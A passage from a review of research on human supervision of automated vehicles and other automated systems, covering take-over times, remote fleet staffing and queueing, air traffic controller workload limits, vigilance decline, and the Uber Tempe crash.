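| Manual driving, memory task | 1.87 s | 2.32 s | 3.45 s | 1.99 s | 4 of 16 |
| Automation, memory task | 2.41 s | 2.92 s | 3.35 s | 1.50 s | 3 of 16 |
| Automation, visual search | 2.21 s | 2.71 s | 2.64 s | 1.40 s | 8 of 16 |

Blocked lanes added about half a second to response times in all three groups, including the drivers who had been in control throughout. Much of the difficulty therefore seems likely to exist without automation. The half second is uncertain because the increase was statistically significant only in comparison with the obstacle in the right lane. The evidence for a smaller safety margin was clearer, and held in comparison with all three empty-road cases.

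This experiment cannot separate the effect of a more complex scene from the effect of having fewer ways to respond. The vehicles on either side gave drivers more to look at, but they also prevented lane changes, so drivers could only brake. Drivers braked at 8 to 9.5 m/s² when the adjacent lanes were blocked and at 3 to 4 m/s² when the lanes were empty, as one would expect if drivers could no longer steer around the obstacle.

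The same group then tested 72 drivers in traffic that still allowed a lane change. The neighbouring lanes held 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the driver's car was always beside a gap when the request came. Half of the drivers were playing Twenty Questions with the experimenter to simulate a phone call.

Traffic delayed drivers' first braking or steering from 2.57 seconds on the empty road to 3.42 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre and 3.51 seconds with 20, but it did not change how soon they put their hands on the wheel. The 0.85-second delay at the lower density is a standardised difference of about 0.7. Drivers evidently moved into position just as fast in traffic but took longer to decide what to do.

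The slower responses were also worse. The shortest time to collision fell from 2.77 seconds to 1.72 seconds at the lower density, a drop at least as large as the extra time drivers took to decide. Drivers also steered more sharply, and more than one in ten take-overs in traffic ended in a crash. The conversation had no significant effect on take-over time.

Doubling the traffic from 10 to 20 vehicles per kilometre made no reliable difference to any measure. One explanation is that having to check the next lane at all causes most of the effect, and a few more vehicles there add little. The experiment tested no densities between 0 and 10, so it doesn't show how few vehicles are enough to cause the delay.

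The 2025 Delft simulator study combined the same three traffic densities with three levels of a memory task, so each of its 57 drivers took over nine times. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* uses these take-overs to predict performance from drivers' characteristics, ratings and eye movements. Its most relevant measure for the effect of traffic is therefore spare capacity, which is a driver's rating of their own ability to handle the take-over minus their rating of how demanding it was.

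Drivers with less spare capacity took longer to act. A statistical model based only on factors such as a driver's age, experience and driving style predicted take-over time with a typical error of 1.31 seconds. Adding spare capacity reduced this to 1.15 seconds and cut the error in predicting how risky the take-over felt by about a quarter. This suggests that the same traffic can be complex for one driver and easy for another. But spare capacity was based on ratings that drivers gave after each take-over, and a slow or frightening take-over may have lowered their opinion of their own ability.

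### What the hazard requires of the driver

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over in a simulator for two different hazards: a pedestrian who had walked into the road and stopped, and a crashed vehicle in the left lane. The drivers met each hazard three times, once with no other task, once during a conversation and once during a memory task.

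The type of hazard had a large effect on how drivers responded. With no other task, they needed about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed vehicle. Adding either task did not change these times significantly. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s², and varied their speed more.

These durations run from the driver's first action until the hazard was cleared, so they are not take-over times. Azimi and colleagues counted a hazard as cleared when the driver stopped, crossed into another lane or passed the obstacle. A driver who changes lanes meets this definition sooner than one who brakes to a halt, so part of the 6.5-second difference reflects which manoeuvre suits which hazard. A longer manoeuvre also does not mean worse driving, because waiting for a pedestrian is the right thing to do.

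The evidence that the task had no effect is also weaker than the title suggests. For the memory task, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect as large as the 1.33-second delay that Zhang and colleagues found for handheld devices. Even a 2.5-second delay would be much smaller than the effect of the hazard, however, so the hazard still mattered more than the task in this experiment.

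Drivers' workload ratings did not differ reliably between the two hazards, even though one took three-quarters longer to handle than the other. Workload questionnaires may therefore be a poor way to measure how complex a take-over is.

### Watching several vehicles

Published estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. These estimates vary partly because many experimenters combined watching with helping, and the time helping takes depends on the task they chose. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University tested watching without helping.

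In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 participants each monitor fleets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 simulated cars in suburban traffic, for 15 minutes per fleet. A 50-inch screen showed the view from each car, a short message about why a car had stopped, and a timer. Participants had to decide whether a stopped car was stuck and, if it was, pass it to an imaginary colleague who would deal with it, then return to watching.

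Most stops were harmless and lasted about 20 seconds. About once every 10 minutes, each car made a longer stop meant to tempt the participant to step in, for example by staying put after the light turned green. A trial with three cars therefore contained four or five longer stops, and a trial with nine cars contained 13 or 14. These lasted 51 seconds on average, so even with nine cars, usually no more than one was in progress at a time.

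Participants were most aware of the situation with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three cars, they tended to micromanage and often passed on cars that didn't need help. Performance can suffer from too little work as well as too much.

Cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers accounted for 54% of the unnecessary interventions, compared with 22% for cars at traffic lights and 17% for cars in congestion. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83 across stops). They also intervened more often when a coloured alert they had come to expect was missing. Passenger stops were long, and nothing on the screen showed how boarding was going, so participants began to suspect a fault.

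According to a Coventry University press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), performance "dropped considerably" with nine cars. But according to the journal article, participants could temporarily manage up to nine cars without significant degradation. The article is the better authority, and it doesn't support "considerably". However, its claim is limited to surges, which are all that 15-minute trials can test. Bogg and Birrell also chose the number of participants to detect a small to medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller decline with nine cars. The results don't justify having someone supervise nine cars for a whole shift.

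Coventry University also reports that participants took 13 seconds to respond on average. Some of this delay was probably deliberate, because most stops ended without help if the participant waited. A car at 50 km/h travels about 180 metres in that time, so monitors who take this long to respond can help a stuck car but can't prevent a collision.

The figure of five to seven cars is for people new to the job, watching cars that each make about six ambiguous stops an hour, and is not a general limit on human ability. If the cars made fewer such stops, one person might be able to watch more of them, but would find it harder to stay attentive. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) note that some commercial plans assume more than 30 vehicles per remote operator. They doubt that this is appropriate, because remote staff divide their attention between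 vehicles and rely on delayed and sometimes unreliable video.

### Several requests at once

Helping a car takes more attention than watching it. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide automated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars requested help at the same time, and participants had 120 seconds to get all of them through.

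Participants guided the car using three methods. In path planning, the software suggested up to three routes and the participant picked one. In waypoint guidance, the participant clicked a series of points for the car to follow. In trajectory guidance, the participant drew the route with the mouse. In all three, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

Participants left more requests unresolved as the number of cars grew, and cars waited longer for attention. The increase was steepest for trajectory guidance. Average workload on the NASA-TLX, here on a scale up to 20, was as follows:

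| Cars requesting help | Workload | Method | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | Path planning | 6.1 |
| 2 | 7.8 | Waypoint guidance | 8.0 |
| 3 | 8.9 | Trajectory guidance | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.5 | | |

Workload rose by 4.0 points with four cars instead of one, and by 3.7 points with trajectory guidance instead of path planning. The work each car required thus mattered almost as much as the number of cars. Colley and colleagues estimate that getting one car through took at least three inputs with path planning and ten with trajectory guidance, unless the participant zoomed out.

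Simultaneous requests made the test harder than normal operation, where requests would usually arrive at different times. But Colley and colleagues also made it easier by leaving out the video delay that real remote staff have to deal with.

### A formula for the size of the fleet

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the fan-out. The usual estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

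Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it. The 1 is the vehicle the operator is dealing with at the moment. If we assume that a car runs for 10 minutes on its own and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11.

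Eleven is the most that could work under ideal conditions. The operator would never rest, and each car would have to need help exactly when the operator had finished with the previous one. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the operator takes 15 seconds to notice the problem and another 15 seconds to understand it, and the car also waits 30 seconds while the operator finishes helping another car, the waiting time is 1 minute and the fan-out falls to 10/2 + 1 = 6. This correction is rough because it treats two kinds of delay alike: a queue holds up only the car, while working out what has happened also occupies the operator. The formula counts both as a loss because a car that stands in the road waiting for help is not under useful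 supervision.

Each time operators switch between cars, they spend seconds understanding the new situation. *FleetAgent* (2026) treats this delay as a practical bottleneck and proposes software that ranks cars by urgency and gives the operator a short explanation of each one's situation. Colley and colleagues' measure of "neglected time", despite its name, is a form of waiting time, since it covers the period when a stopped car needs help but isn't getting it.

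### Staffing a fleet that asks for help

Waymo's 70 assistants serve some 3,000 cars, or about 43 each. This ratio is not comparable with the five to seven cars per monitor that worked best in Coventry. A monitor's work grows with the number of cars on the screen, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so their work depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes to answer.

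Waymo doesn't publish either figure, so the following numbers are assumed. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, the assistants receive 50 requests a minute. If each request takes 60 seconds, it occupies 50 assistants on average:

3,000 requests per hour × 1/60 hour = 50 assistants

The fan-out formula gives the same result. A car that runs for 59 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help has a fan-out of 60, so 3,000 cars would need 50 assistants. With 70 on duty, each would be busy about 71% of the time. If the cars needed help twice as often, they would need 100 assistants, and the queue would grow with only 70 on duty.

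Some spare staff are necessary even at the normal rate, because requests don't arrive evenly. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for the share of requests that find everyone busy:

P = (aᵏ / k!) / (a⁰/0! + a¹/1! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here k is the number of assistants on duty and a is the average number that the requests would occupy. If a = 50, no assistant would be free for about 10% of requests with 50 on duty, about 2% with 60, and 0.14% with 70.

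By the same formula, requests are less likely to wait when all the assistants work in one large pool. If Waymo divided the 70 assistants into ten teams of seven, each with a tenth of the cars, about 12% of requests would arrive when the whole team was busy. This is because one team may have a queue while another has nothing to do.

Hickert and colleagues applied this approach to automated cars joining motorways. They simulated a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties, and assumed that a remote supervisor would watch a merge only if the car could come into conflict with another vehicle. This required over 99% fewer supervisors than putting one in every car. Their calculation doesn't show whether those supervisors could respond in time. A merge lasts only seconds, and the Coventry participants took 13 seconds to respond to a stationary car.

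Hickert and colleagues also cite one of the few public figures on how often robotaxis have needed help. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At an assumed average speed of 12 mph, that is 2.4 to 4.8 interventions an hour for each car. If 3,000 cars needed help this often, for a minute each time, they would occupy an average of 120 to 240 assistants.

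Waymo's 70 assistants can provide at most 4,200 minutes of help an hour, or 1.4 minutes for each of its 3,000 cars. If all the cars are on the road and the queue of requests isn't growing, the average car uses no more help than that.

### The San Francisco power cut

The staffing formula assumes that cars need help independently of one another. This assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many asked for confirmation at the same time, which overwhelmed its assistants. The company suspended its service in the city until the next day.

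A small part of a fleet can overload the whole pool in this way. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 cars each reach a dark signal every 2 minutes and ask for confirmation half the time. Even if an assistant needs only 20 seconds to answer, these requests would occupy 50 people. Together with the 50 in the example above, that makes 100, which is more than the 70 on duty.

The backlog would not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no further requests. In a simplified case, all 3,000 cars send requests twice as often as usual, each request takes a minute to answer, and the cars stand still until they get an answer. The queue would reach about 235 cars after 10 minutes and level off at about 830, with each car waiting almost 12 minutes. Waymo's cars don't usually stop while they wait, so the real figures would be lower. Still, a system that normally answers almost every request immediately can quickly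 leave hundreds of cars waiting.

Hiring enough assistants for such a day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo instead chose to reduce the number of requests. According to Waymo, the confirmations were a precaution introduced when its operation was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Reducing requests makes the service less dependent on its staff, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, when one is most likely to be useful.

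In a report on operations centres for automated vehicles, MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the US government, recommends that companies develop, test and operate remote assistance as a safety-critical function until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. The power cut supports this recommendation, because slow answers alone were enough to block junctions.

### Limits on air traffic controllers' workload

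Air traffic control has an explicit method for keeping the number of aircraft within what a controller can handle. It divides the airspace into sectors, each the responsibility of one controller or a small team. In the United States, every sector has an alert threshold called the Monitor Alert Parameter. When the forecast number of aircraft exceeds it, traffic managers consider rerouting or delaying some of them.

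The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) derives the starting value from the average time that an aircraft spends in the sector:

limit = minutes in the sector × 5/3, up to a maximum of 18

The limit is 10 aircraft if they stay in the sector for 6 minutes and 17 if they stay for 10 minutes. Chen and colleagues also cite a maximum of 17 from research on controllers. The factor of 5/3 is equivalent to assuming that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of the controller's time, so this is a fan-out calculation. An aircraft that spends 600 seconds in the sector and needs 36 seconds of work has a neglect time of 564 seconds, which gives a limit of 564/36 + 1, or about 16.7 aircraft.

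The number of aircraft alone is a poor predictor of a controller's workload. Twelve aircraft flying level in the same direction need little attention, while twelve that are climbing, descending and crossing each other's paths can keep a controller fully occupied. In the 1990s, researchers working with NASA and the FAA developed a measure called dynamic density to capture this difference. It starts with the number of aircraft and adds points for each one changing heading, speed or altitude, for aircraft that are close together, and for conflicts that are likely to develop. The researchers weighted these factors to match controllers' own judgements.

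A simple complexity score might count 1 for each aircraft, then add 2 for each one that is changing altitude and 4 for each likely conflict. Twelve aircraft in level flight with no likely conflicts would score 12. If five of them were changing altitude and there were three likely conflicts, the score would be 12 + 10 + 12 = 34. Such scores match controllers' workload better than the number of aircraft does, but the right weights vary from sector to sector, which helps explain why simple limits on the number of aircraft are still in use.

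When a sector becomes too busy, supervisors can split it between two controllers and merge the parts again when traffic is light. The benefit depends on where the new boundary runs. If it separates two streams of traffic, each controller has about half the aircraft. If it cuts across a single stream, every aircraft passes through both sectors, and both controllers have to accept it and talk to its pilot. The FAA's formula reflects this extra work. A sector that aircraft cross in 10 minutes has a limit of 17 aircraft, but two successive 5-minute sectors have limits of 8 each, or 16 together.

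A robotaxi operator could use the same methods by counting ambiguous stops and open requests as well as cars, bringing in more staff as the load grew, and holding cars back before the queue became too long. Holding cars back is the most important of these in a crisis. Air traffic managers can use flight plans to forecast the load on a sector, and keep aircraft on the ground when they expect it to exceed the limit. Waymo suspended its service after cars had already stopped in the street, but it would have had difficulty acting sooner because a power cut comes without notice.

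### One pilot and many drones

Under the FAA's Part 107, which covers most commercial flights by small drones in the US, a person needs a waiver to act as pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. Companies that stage light shows get these waivers, and one person may then be responsible for hundreds of drones. They can supervise that many because the drones follow a programmed routine over a closed area. The pilot watches the show as a whole and can stop it, but doesn't have to understand what each drone is doing.

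Delivery drones are closer to robotaxis, since each flies its own route and can have its own problems. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Under the proposal, staff would supervise highly automated flights instead of piloting each aircraft, and a company with the simpler of two kinds of authorisation could have up to 100 delivery drones in the air at once. This cap limits the size of the fleet but does not determine each person's workload, which depends, as with robotaxis, on how often the drones need help, how long each problem takes to solve, and how many drones are likely to have the same problem at once, for example when the wind rises across a whole city.

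## Sustained attention, workload and fatigue

Bogg and Birrell found that remote monitors with too few cars to watch often step in when nothing is wrong. A driver with little to do may instead miss the one moment when they need to act. Researchers explain such failures with several concepts that overlap in everyday speech but predict different mistakes.

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long watch. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) uses "underload" to mean a state in which a task places very little mental demand on the driver. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* distinguishes three sources of fatigue: long monotony, long demanding work, and lack of sleep. Distraction means attending to something other than the task.

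| State | What happens to the operator | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Keeps watching but detects less as time passes | Misses a faint or rare signal late in the watch |
| High workload | Has more to do than attention allows | Deals with one problem and misses another |
| Underload | Has little to do, so the mind drifts | Responds slowly when something finally happens |
| Fatigue | Becomes tired or sleepy | Lapses for seconds, or falls asleep |
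| Distraction | Attends to something else | Misses even an obvious hazard, perhaps in the first minute |

One state can lead to another. Underload turns into distraction when a bored driver picks up a phone, which also adds to the driver's workload. The remedies still differ, since rest helps a tired driver but not one who wants to read a message.

### Mackworth's clock

The classic vigilance test dates from the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each of the next three. The decline disappeared when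 Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. A telephone call in the middle of the watch also temporarily restored their performance.

One explanation is that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. Detection should then get worse when the watching is more difficult or when the operator has to do a second task. The rival explanation is that monotony gives the mind too little to do, so attention drifts to other thoughts. A second task should then help, as long as it doesn't interfere with the watching.

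A falling detection rate doesn't always mean that people see less. They may simply have become more reluctant to respond. Researchers separate the two by also counting false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, and d′ (sensitivity) measures how well someone can tell signals from harmless events. In an invented example, an observer starts with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, so d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. An hour later the hit rate is 75%. If false alarms have fallen to 1%, d′ is about 3.0, and the observer has only become more cautious about reporting signals. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to about 2.3, and the observer has become worse at recognising signals.

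### Watching for hazards from an automated car

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton ran this kind of test in a driving simulator. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation could not detect, which were cars stopped dangerously at junctions. They only had to press a button when they saw one, not brake or steer. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards and responded more slowly at the end than at the beginning. They described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

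The same researchers then tested 60 drivers and varied the difficulty of the monitoring task by making cars appear every two or four seconds, on a predictable or unpredictable side of the road. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes, and even in the first 10 minutes the success rate was at best close to 88%, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Most of the loss came between the first 10 minutes and the second.

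Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars came more often or from an unpredictable side, which fits the theory that sustained monitoring exhausts mental resources. The theory also predicts that detection declines faster in these harder conditions, but the differences in decline were not statistically significant. Drivers became less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to press the button to report a hazard. Some of that reluctance may have come from the practice drive, in which dangerous cars were about twice as common.

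These experiments are better evidence that detection declines than of how much drivers miss on real roads. In the 2019 experiment, each car was visible through fog for only a third of a second, and a dangerous one stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Dangerous cars also appeared at least once every 75 seconds on average. Real Level 2 systems fail much less often, so drivers are less likely to expect a failure, but the hazard is usually larger and visible for longer. A review by Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance experiments and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving.

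Manual drivers also tire, so a decline in performance during automated driving may not be caused by the automation. Greenlee and his colleagues compared manual and automated driving in 2022. Manual drivers performed as well at the end as at the start, while drivers of the automated car made more false alarms and became worse at recognising hazards.

*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2023) reports how quickly people responded to test signals on real roads in four cars with Level 2 systems, including a Tesla Model 3. Average response times were the same with and without the automation, but they rose faster over the drive when it was on. Other on-road results show drivers responding faster as an automated drive went on. Responding to a test signal is also a different task from noticing that the car is heading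 for a barrier.

Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but Demanding*, tested the two explanations against each other. They had 117 people watch a 45-minute video of an automated drive and press a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line, as 68 of 1,350 cars did. One group only watched. A second group also answered eight simple general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third answered eight questions about the road, such as what the speed limit was.

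The group with general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups, or about 1.4 misses per person instead of 3.7. The questions didn't make participants respond any faster. Exhaustion alone would not explain why extra questions helped, and boredom alone would not explain why questions about the road didn't. Mishler and Chen conclude that both explanations are partly right, and that the road questions engaged people but also made them look away from the oncoming cars. The general-knowledge questions may also have worked as short breaks.

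### Does Level 2 automation leave drivers with too little to do?

A common argument against Level 2 automation is that it underloads drivers, which makes them worse supervisors. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is the best test of whether it underloads them. It pooled 41 studies, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, that compared Level 2 with manual driving and had 1,482 participants in total.

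In the table, a positive number means more during Level 2 driving. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, drivers' own ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, physiological measures | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, behavioural measures | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
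| Looking away from what matters for driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Non-driving tasks, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The most reliable result is that drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. Road and simulator studies did not differ significantly on this, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

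The finding on non-driving tasks is much weaker than the overall figure suggests. It depends largely on three groups of simulator participants, while the seven groups on real roads showed no significant increase. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in this result. However, researchers in the road studies often sat in the car or restricted phone use, so these studies may underestimate how much people do other tasks when alone.

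Average workload was practically the same in both modes, on the road and in simulators. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 0.15 standard deviations. But the average combines conflicting measures. Drivers tended to rate Level 2 as less demanding, while their slower reactions to test signals suggested it was slightly more demanding. Slow reactions are hard to interpret because overloaded and bored drivers may both respond late.

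These results count against the simple claim that Level 2 automation harms supervision by reducing workload. Vasta and Biondi propose that drivers regulate their own workload. In their account, when the car takes over some of the work, drivers look around or find something else to do until they are occupied again, so their workload stays the same but they pay less attention to the road.

In studies where people did an extra task during both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as more demanding by 0.58 standard deviations. Without an extra task, the difference was only 0.06. Automation may therefore free some mental capacity, which affects the ratings only when people have a set task to use it for. However, only five studies included such a task.

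Averages over a whole drive may also hide underload that develops slowly. In a simulator study by Saxby and colleagues, manual drivers and those with automation rated their workload similarly after drives of 10 and 30 minutes, but after 50 minutes the manual drivers reported a higher workload.

### Sleepiness at Level 3

The evidence for underload is stronger at Level 3, where drivers no longer have to watch the road. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) took 23 people around a test track in an automated Volkswagen Golf. Each person spent 17 minutes at Level 2, 17 at Level 3 and 17 driving manually, while electrodes recorded their brain activity.

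In one study, participants rated their workload lower at Level 3 automation than at Level 2 (d = 0.54) or in manual driving (d = 0.69). They were also sleepier at Level 3 than in manual driving, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale (d = 0.41), and their brain activity changed in a way that researchers associate with drowsiness. Sleepiness did not differ significantly between Levels 2 and 3. The rides were short, the track was monotonous, and the study did not measure how well people took over driving.

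Remote monitors may also have trouble staying alert throughout a shift, but experiments on them have been too short to show this. Bogg and Birrell's trials lasted 15 minutes each, and Mackworth's volunteers did best in the first half hour. Remote assistants who answer a steady stream of requests probably have less trouble staying alert, because each request gives them something to do.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

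On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one safety driver on board. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the safety driver had repeatedly looked at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

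The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her and failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay to prevent braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. Uber's system also disabled the car's original emergency braking while it was in control.

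An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. If we assume a speed of 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 29 metres to stop, so the driver had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue, alcohol and drugs as factors. The immediate cause was distraction. Declining vigilance in Mackworth's sense also explains little, because his volunteers missed signals while looking at the dial. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers weakly, and failing to guard against complacency, which means checking the automation less than its reliability warrants.

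The job had become more monotonous and solitary. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the safety driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and introduced real-time monitoring. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

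It is hard to say how much the design of the job contributed to the distraction. Vasta and Biondi's theory predicts that people with too little to do will look for something else to do, and a phone is the obvious choice. But many other safety drivers did the same job without a fatal crash, and we can't tell from one case whether a second person would have kept this driver watching the road.

### Cameras and reminders

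Most car makers have dealt with inattention by detecting it and then warning the driver. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven Level 2 systems on the market around 2017. Only General Motors used a camera to watch the driver. The others mostly relied on indirect signs, such as whether the driver was touching or turning the steering wheel, and Infiniti's system seemed not to react to inattention at all.

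Tesla's system had the most warning stages. After the first message it added a flashing border, then beeps, and after 30 seconds it notified the driver that automated steering would be unavailable for the rest of the trip. The hazard lights came on after 37 seconds, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about a kilometre.

Cameras have since become common, but they don't guarantee a good system. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its first ratings of how well partial automation systems keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

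Drivers also learn to work around reminders. In another 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings. As the weeks went by, the drivers learned how the warnings worked and the warnings became less likely to escalate, but the drivers did other things in between and didn't necessarily watch the road more. About half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the system to detect it.

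Crash data suggest that inattention is a serious problem for Level 2 systems. When the US road safety agency closed its investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it had enough data on 109 crashes to judge when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Because the agency looked only at crashes, the figures don't show how often drivers noticed hazards in time.

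A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a steering sensor, but it can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. In the test-vehicle experiment by Victor and colleagues, some drivers crashed with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the obstacle. Cameras are therefore better at preventing phone use and sleep than at preventing mind-wandering.

### Extra tasks, conversation and breaks

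If an idle mind is part of the problem, giving drivers a little more to do may help. Mishler and Chen cite a 1985 experiment in which truck drivers in a simulator drove better when they had a short voice task every 15 minutes. Continuous tasks that load the memory tend to make driving worse. Extra tasks seem to help when they are short and infrequent and don't require looking away from the road, whereas using a handheld device slows the driver's response.

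In a study by Mahajan and colleagues, a voice agent played recorded messages to drivers every three minutes during a 30-minute Level 3 drive. These drivers were less sleepy than those without the agent and had no microsleeps. In a follow-up study, drivers with the agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully.

In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested real conversation with a language-model agent in an automated car on a test track. Forty people each rode for 50 minutes, and 25 of them had a two-minute chat with the agent near the end. The agent might ask what they could see or whether they had noticed any wildlife. The researchers found that the agent helped people stay alert, based on sleepiness ratings, video and interviews. Because each person had only one chat, late in the ride, the study can't show whether the effect would last once the agent is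 no longer a novelty.

Mackworth's experiments support giving operators breaks, but breaks are easier to arrange for some operators than for others. A company can rotate safety drivers or remote monitors every half hour. A driver alone on a motorway can only stop or drive manually, and driving manually is a break from monitoring but not a full rest.

### Six groups of solutions

Cabrall and colleagues sorted proposals for keeping supervisors engaged into six groups and counted how many of the influential studies on human-automation interaction recommended each.

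| Solution | Example | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip Level 2 | Under 5% |
| Reduce the role | Limit how long or where the automation drives | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Let the driver feel in control | Under 20% |
| Shape behaviour | Training, selection, game-like rewards | About 50% |
| Support the person's thinking | Show what the automation is doing | About 70% or more |
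| Use the surroundings | Take account of the road and the traffic | About 70% or more |

The shares measure how popular the solutions are, not how well they work. The two most popular solutions try to help the supervisor do the job without changing it, although the evidence on declining vigilance suggests that the job is a large part of the problem. Researchers who study supervision may also be less likely to recommend eliminating it. Robotaxi companies have largely eliminated supervision by a person in the car, except during testing.

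### Pilots and controllers

Air traffic control resembles Mackworth's test more than driving does, and researchers have long worried that automation would increase the resemblance. In a 1979 experiment at the FAA's medical research institute, Richard Thackray, Mark Touchstone and a colleague had people watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. People became slower to notice changes over the session when the screen showed 16 aircraft, but not when it showed 4 or 8. In a 1989 study with 16 aircraft, Thackray and Touchstone found that people also got worse over two hours at spotting conflicts between two aircraft at the same altitude.

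This fits the theory of exhausted resources better than that of an idle mind, since performance declined least among the people with the least to watch. But the participants were not trained controllers, and they only watched. Controllers also talk to pilots and accept each aircraft into their sector, which may protect their vigilance. Mishler and Chen cite an experiment by Pop and colleagues in which the decline disappeared when people had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. Automation that removes such routine actions could therefore make controllers less vigilant even if it reduces their workload.

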